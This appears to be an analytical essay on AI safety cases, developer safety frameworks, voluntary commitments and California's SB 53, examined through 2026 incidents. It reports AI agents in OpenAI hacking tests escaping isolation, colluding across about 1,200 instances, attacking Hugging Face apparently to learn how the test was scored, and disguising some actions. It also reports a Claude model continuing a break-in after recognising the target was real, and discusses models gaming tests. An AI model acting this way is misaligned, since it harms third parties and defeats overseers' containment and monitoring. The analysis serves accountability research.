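Lee and colleagues sort the arguments in AI safety cases into five types: demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based and normative. An argument that a system is safe because it conforms to a set of rules seems to be normative, though Lee and colleagues expect real safety cases to mix the types. Buhl and colleagues say the claim that conforming to the rules makes a system safe needs its own justification, which includes defending the choice of thresholds and explaining why a model below them is safe enough to release.

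The two premises are hard to support together. If the framework consists of rules like "publish a risk report every six months", an auditor can easily confirm that the developer complied, but the second premise is very doubtful, because a company can publish reports on time about a dangerous model. If the framework instead contains the rule "release no model until its risks are acceptable", the second premise is true by definition. But nobody can confirm the first premise without working out whether the risks are acceptable, and the framework does not help with that. OpenAI's rule about sufficiently minimised risks is close to this second kind.

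Anthropic's old pledge was also close to it. The present policy explicitly allows the second premise to be false. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems such as its own impose a high absolute risk, but decides to proceed partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's, its risk report must compare the company with its competitors and discuss the benefits of proceeding. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic could meet all these requirements for a model that is still part of a very dangerous situation.

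The premise still holds if "unacceptable" means "adding a lot to the existing risk", but this definition changes the conclusion considerably. If ten companies each had a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure), each could truthfully say that removing its model would eliminate only about a tenth of the risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe would still be about 1 percent a year, even if all ten companies complied with their frameworks.

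### The threshold for novel biological weapons

Anthropic changed its threshold for "novel" chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, which makes it a useful test of the second premise. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Under the current wording, the model must be able to substitute for scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. The potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

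In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the new threshold strictly harder to cross and the change a weakening of the policy. He is right about the amount of help a model has to provide, but not about the damage, because the new wording covers more weapons than version 3.0 did.

Suppose a model doubles a well-resourced team's chance of success but can't replace the specialist. This is arguably significant help, so the model could have crossed the old threshold, but it falls below the new one. If 20 teams are trying, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per year without the model, the model adds 20 × 1/10,000, or 1/500, to the expected number of successful attacks each year. That is 20,000 times the limit that Buhl and colleagues use in their example of an acceptable risk. These figures are invented and may be far too high, but somebody has to show that the real ones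 are low enough before the second premise can be used.

Anthropic revised the threshold to match the threat it is worried about, and the new definition describes scarce expertise as the primary barrier to such weapons. If that is right, a model that can't supply the expertise should add little risk. This is a linking premise about how weapons programmes fail, and evidence could support or refute it. Mowshowitz objects that the threshold now treats expertise as the only bottleneck that matters. A history of failed programmes, or experiments comparing teams with and without specialists on harmless versions of the same tasks, would help to settle how much expertise matters.

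Wrongly judging a model to be below the threshold would weaken its safeguards but not remove them entirely. The model may still need the ASL-3 protections because of a lower threshold for existing kinds of weapon. If a model crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic must extend those protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and share recommendations about them with governments.

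Anthropic's plan for itself is less demanding than its recommendations for the whole industry. The plan requires protections at least as strong as ASL-3, while the recommendations would probably include security at RAND's fourth level out of five. Anthropic could therefore carry out its plan in full for a model above the threshold and still fall short of what it thinks would keep the risk reliably low.

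Frameworks can also omit a danger. According to notes published under the name hugobowne on the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released the model only to partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The notes attribute this restriction to the model's cyber capabilities, not to a requirement in Anthropic's policy. If the notes are accurate, Anthropic did not treat following the policy as sufficient for a general release. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it was not meant to settle every question about a release. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy listed cyber operations as under assessment but not as a formal category, and that version 3.0 no longer mentions them.

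### What does "very low" risk mean?

The closest thing to an outcome claim in Anthropic's documents is its rating of the risk that a model will act harmfully on its own. The report on Opus 4.6 argues that the model poses no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. It excludes threats centered on deliberate misuse by people.

A catastrophe might not refute this claim. Suppose a model secretly planted a flaw in the training of its successor, and the successor caused a disaster two years later. Investigators might never trace the disaster to the earlier model. Even if they did, the disaster could still have been very unlikely. A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for the claim, and the same is true of Buhl and colleagues' numerical threshold.

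Discoveries short of a disaster would be more informative. If Anthropic's monitors caught a model secretly altering the results of safety tests, most people would conclude that the model was more dangerous than they had thought. But Anthropic could still call the risk "very low" unless it had stated beforehand which discoveries would raise the rating. Such a list would make it possible to refute the claim long before a disaster, just as a list of foreseen conditions makes it possible to refute a claim about design.

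The same label can cover different levels of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives a rating of "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Reporting the increase is useful, but a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

Some risk ratings depend on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties. Lee and colleagues think such comparisons are common for AI because evaluators have no settled standard of safe behaviour. If the assessment of Fable 5 was wrong, the assessment of Opus 5 may contain the same error. Increases in risk that are too small for evaluators to detect can also compound. For example, if each model were 20 percent riskier than the one before, the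 tenth successor would be about six times as risky as the original (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about comparisons. It praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, and doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. It objects that some verdicts, including the "very low" rating for alignment, are more confident than the methods justify. Anthropic's own policy also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would get the same results as one that always behaves well.

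OpenAI had to make a similar judgement about training, because a model that can use computers may do damage before it is released. In August 2026, after a security incident involving its models, the company put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's plan to test its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The phrase "more evidence" doesn't specify an amount, so almost any favourable result would satisfy the condition.

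A safety case for a training run would need a more definite claim, such as that the model won't reach any computer outside the training environment. One unauthorised connection would refute it. The developer would then have to explain what the model could attempt at each stage of training, why the barriers should stop it, and how quickly staff would notice a failure. OpenAI has at least one rule that could form part of such a case. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a process if its teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was a false alarm. An auditor with access to the logs could check whether the company follows this rule. Whether 30 minutes is soon enough depends on what a model could do in that time.

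### The developers' defence

Developers can reply that there is no failure rate to report, because the worst outcomes have never happened and a new model has no service record. A company can instead describe what it will do, and outsiders can inspect that description.

Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Developers who must act before the results arrive have to rely on judgement, and it is better that they publish how they will make it. Regulators of safety-critical software faced much the same choice and often settled on rules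 about management for similar reasons.

The defence works only if someone checks more than the procedures. About once a year, Anthropic will pay an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedural commitments. The policy states that this review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could flag a missing risk report, but would have no duty to check whether a report completed on time had reached the right conclusion.

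Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report's conclusions only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't assess it. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or Trust decide whether the redactions are that extensive. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Williams and Freund describe the general arrangement as Anthropic "grading its own homework". Anthropic replies that there are no well-established organisations to do this work, and that it is treating outside review as an experiment.

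The defence is also too broad, because some outcomes are quite easy to measure. Anthropic already pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and plans to build an internal team that is better at finding them than all of those outsiders combined. Such a developer could predict, before release, that skilled testers will obtain dangerous biological instructions in no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts over the following year. It would have to define "skilled" and "dangerous", and real attackers might do better than the testers. To bound the chance of a catastrophe, it would also need assumptions about how many people would try and what they could do with the instructions. But if the testers succeeded 30 times in 10,000 attempts, the result would show that the developer's claim was almost certainly false and that its predicted limit was too low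 by a factor of about three.

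## Have AI developers' commitments and safeguards held?

Most checks on whether AI companies keep their promises rely on documents the companies publish, which can show that a company has a policy but seldom whether the policy works. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents gave outsiders a rare chance to compare what a developer had said about a safeguard with what happened.

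### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to have people probe their models for dangerous behaviour, to report on the models' capabilities and limits, and to protect the models' weights. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who stole them could run the model.)

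*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Wang, Huang and colleagues searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where those documents showed the company had done what the indicator described. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, and the average was 53.

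A low score doesn't mean a company broke its word, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly. The average score for securing model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had never described it, and Wang and colleagues accept that describing it in full could weaken it.

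Some points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined a US government consortium on AI safety. Only seven got the next point, which required evidence that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against those steps, because the commitment was too broad for them to judge which should count for more.

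Two researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements before the whole group discussed them. Random yes-or-no scoring would have produced about 240 disagreements. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments. OpenAI led Anthropic by only one indicator, so the difference means very little.

The study therefore measured disclosure, and it measured conduct only as far as companies described it. It did not measure results. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies report on this afterwards.

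### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a further set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More companies joined later. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't sufficiently mitigate its risks. They also promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in February 2025.

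METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the frameworks. In March 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 companies that had published one, including a draft from xAI, and named others, such as 01.AI, that had signed the commitments but had not published a framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked whether the original 16 companies had kept the whole promise. Its press release, published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), reported that most had missed at least part of it, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI.

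METR lists Meta among the companies that had published a framework, and the Midas Project lists it among those that fell short. Both can be right, because METR recorded whether a document existed and the Midas Project judged whether the company had done everything it promised.

Neither tracker could test the promise to hold back a system that is too dangerous, which is the promise that matters most for preventing harm. Each company judges its own risks under this promise, as OpenAI does under its promise about models with "High" capability.

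### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack into software. It ran them as agents, meaning each model could take actions on a computer as well as write text. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to have no open internet access and no contact with each other.

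From 8 July some of them had both. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents reached the systems that run Hugging Face's public service and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents were responsible.

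OpenAI's posts about the incident don't cite any earlier public promise that such tests were sealed off, so the break-in can't simply be called a broken commitment. The posts do show how OpenAI's description of the safeguard changed. OpenAI (2026) first described the safeguard on 21 July and updated that post a week later. On 26 August it published a technical report and a longer post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

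| Date | How OpenAI described the safeguard | Kind of claim | How the break-in bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Tests "run in a highly isolated environment" | Property of the product | Strong evidence against it |
| 28 July | The environment "did not provide the models with direct Internet access" | Property of the product | Little, because the agents used an indirect route |
| 26 August, post | "controls designed to isolate them from the internet" | Design intent | None |
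| 26 August, post | OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox, as it calls the isolated environment | Process | None |
| 26 August, report | "multiple security measures intended to isolate model activity" | Design intent | None |

The break-in is strong evidence against only the first of these descriptions, which OpenAI wrote in the present tense in the same post that announced the escape. The later wording is more accurate, and OpenAI used it while admitting that the controls had failed. But the technical report still has a section heading stating that such tests "were conducted in a secure environment".

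The claim that OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox is probably true, and a safety case could easily have cited it. But it supports a claim about containment only if nothing inside the sandbox could find a weakness that the testers had missed. That assumption is reasonable for most software but poor for models that OpenAI is testing for their ability to find weaknesses, and these agents did find previously unknown flaws.

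On 9 July, the day after the agents reached the internet, OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models to the public. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also made a claim about capability, stating that in testing the models were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

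These statements don't quite contradict each other. A different model, which OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of the attack. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the released models, repeated part of it and copied some private test data to a public page. The system card's results from particular tests could also be accurate. But a reader who took them to mean that GPT-5.6 Sol could play no part in breaking into a well-defended company would have been wrong within days.

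### Would the other safeguards have worked?

OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous behaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It reports that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Like Cruise's claim that updated software would have kept its car still, this claim is about a replay of one event. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the replay is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of attack.

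An earlier alert also prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June. Staff investigated, linked the activity to a hacking test, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

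OpenAI quantified one claim about the remaining safeguards. In a test it built after the incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have been left, and a few agents could still do a lot of damage. The real effect might have been larger, because many agents joined only after reading messages from others. An outcome claim would need the rate that remains after the reduction, which OpenAI doesn't give.

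The independent investigation supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its claims about safeguards. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI unpaid, though they used its models for free in their analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not check OpenAI's own report or its planned repairs.

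The investigators also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Whoever is right about the extent, a safety case that relies on transcripts now needs evidence that they are accurate.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

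OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into an organisation's real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that three organisations were affected and that the earliest incident was in April.

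Anthropic's post doesn't cite an earlier public promise about isolation either. But Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The false claim probably contributed to the harm, since the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

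In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into the third organisation's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

"These tests are designed to be isolated" would have been true of both companies if "designed" refers to what the developer intended. If it refers to the safeguards actually built, the statement would have been true of OpenAI, which had barriers that the agents got past, but false of Anthropic, which had no barrier between the tests and the internet. Inspecting the test machines could have exposed Anthropic's mistake in April, but an inspector at OpenAI would have found the controls in place.

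Anthropic wrote afterwards that running tests without the usual protections "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". This form of claim is better than "designed to be isolated" because it gives a condition that somebody has to check. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, which is another prediction about what would happen in a replay.

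Anthropic also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. That fairly describes how the models got onto the internet. It fits the first organisation's case less well, because in all four of those runs Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic admits that the line between the two kinds of failure isn't sharp. It was encouraged that its newest model stopped by itself, but warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents.

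Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic could have truthfully claimed that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its test runs led to a break-in, even though three organisations had been broken into. An outcome claim has to use a unit that matters to the people at risk. Here that would be break-ins per year, which rise with the number of tests even if each test is no more dangerous than before.

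The incidents also show that a company's knowing of no failures can be weak evidence that there were none. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review in July. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study. None of its 30 indicators measured whether a company could contain a model during a test, so the incidents don't show that the scores were wrong. The incidents also don't show that companies with low scores are safer, because OpenAI and Anthropic both run many hacking tests on very capable models and published what they found, while a company that never looked through its records would have had nothing to disclose.

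### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made some safety commitments legally binding when it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These companies also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are complying.

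A developer's claim that it followed its framework can therefore be checked against a published text, and the developer can be penalized if the claim is false. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the state's attorney general would enforce the bill through a civil penalty, with the amount still to be decided. The final law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53's requirements are mostly about process. A company's framework must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the law sets no limit on how large those risks may be. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply by following it.

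The law comes closer to regulating claims about outcomes where it forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. If a developer announced that its model had less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing such an incident while its own staff estimated one in a thousand, the attorney general would have grounds to sue. But the law doesn't require developers to announce a figure. A statement like "the risk is very low" is safest legally because it would be hard to prove false. American courts similarly found general assurances too vague for investors to rely on.

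Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. One kind is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't seem to have injured anyone, so it would not qualify. Another kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether this covers agents that disguised their actions during a hacking test.

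Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so companies there will no longer be the only judges of their own compliance. An audit against a company's own framework would still test process rather than outcomes. If the framework changed during the year, as Anthropic's often has, the auditor might also have to work out which version applied to each decision.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signs it does not violate the law merely by breaking its commitments. Ordinary laws against deception might still apply if the company falsely told customers or investors that it was complying.

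### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for only weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more definite, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

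Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported the complaint. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. If so, it had failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to do.

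OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company had said in the safety report it released with the model that the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

Suppose that OpenAI had not put the safeguards in place. Whether it complied then depends on what the framework means and on what the model can do:

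| Reading of the framework | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability is enough to require the safeguards | Broke the framework | Broke the framework |
| Both capabilities are needed | Complied | Broke the framework |

OpenAI complied in only one of the four cases, the one where it is right both about the wording and that the model lacks long-range autonomy, which is a capability claim. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider gave OpenAI a 70 percent chance of being right on each and treated the two as independent. The chance that OpenAI complied would then be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. An auditor could not settle this compliance claim from records without also making a judgement about the model.

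OpenAI published its interpretation of the rule with the model, so it didn't invent that interpretation to answer the complaint. But it already knew which model the interpretation would apply to. Outsiders have less reason to trust a company's clarification of a rule if it comes when the rule becomes inconvenient than if it comes a year earlier.

The original ambiguity also makes it unclear whether OpenAI changed its framework. If both capabilities were always needed, the safety report only explained an existing rule. If High cyber capability was enough by itself, the report removed a requirement, which raises the second legal question of whether SB 53's rules on publishing changes apply.

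SB 53 also protects a company's statements if they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. An ambiguous rule makes this defence easier, because more than one reading may be reasonable. A judge could prefer the Midas Project's reading and still find that OpenAI hadn't made an unlawful false statement about compliance. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, but it also gives a company that writes its own rules some reason to leave them unclear.

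A ruling on whether OpenAI broke its framework would provide little evidence about harm, because GPT-5.3-Codex might have behaved well without the extra safeguards even if OpenAI broke the framework, and might have needed them even if OpenAI complied.

### What would a clean audit leave unknown?

Going by OpenAI's later account, an auditor visiting on 7 July 2026, the day the company resumed its hacking tests, could have reported that everything was in order, and agents would still have reached the internet the next day. She could have confirmed that OpenAI had tested the sandbox and that staff had investigated an alert its security tool raised in June. She could also have confirmed that they had responded to a second alert on 5 July by blocking the weaknesses they knew about and reporting one to the software's supplier. She might have noticed that the monitors weren't running on the tests,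 but OpenAI didn't require them there until after the incident.

How much a clean audit should reassure us depends on how hard it would be for a dangerous company to pass. Suppose that 20 percent of companies have inadequate safeguards, and that 90 percent of those companies would pass the audit, compared with 95 percent of the rest. Among companies that pass, the share with inadequate safeguards is

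(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.19.

The audit reduces our doubt from 20 percent to only 19 percent. If only 10 percent of companies with inadequate safeguards would pass, the same calculation gives about 2.6 percent. These figures are invented too, and nobody has measured the real ones for any AI company's framework. An audit that checks whether reports came out on time is probably closer to the first case. An audit closer to the second would need to include tests that inadequate safeguards usually fail.

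Anthropic ran a test of that kind when it searched its own records for break-ins. Within two days it found three incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. If it had found none in 141,006 runs, Anthropic could have claimed with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 47,000 such runs leads to a break-in. That claim would depend on the search missing nothing and on future models behaving like the ones in the records.
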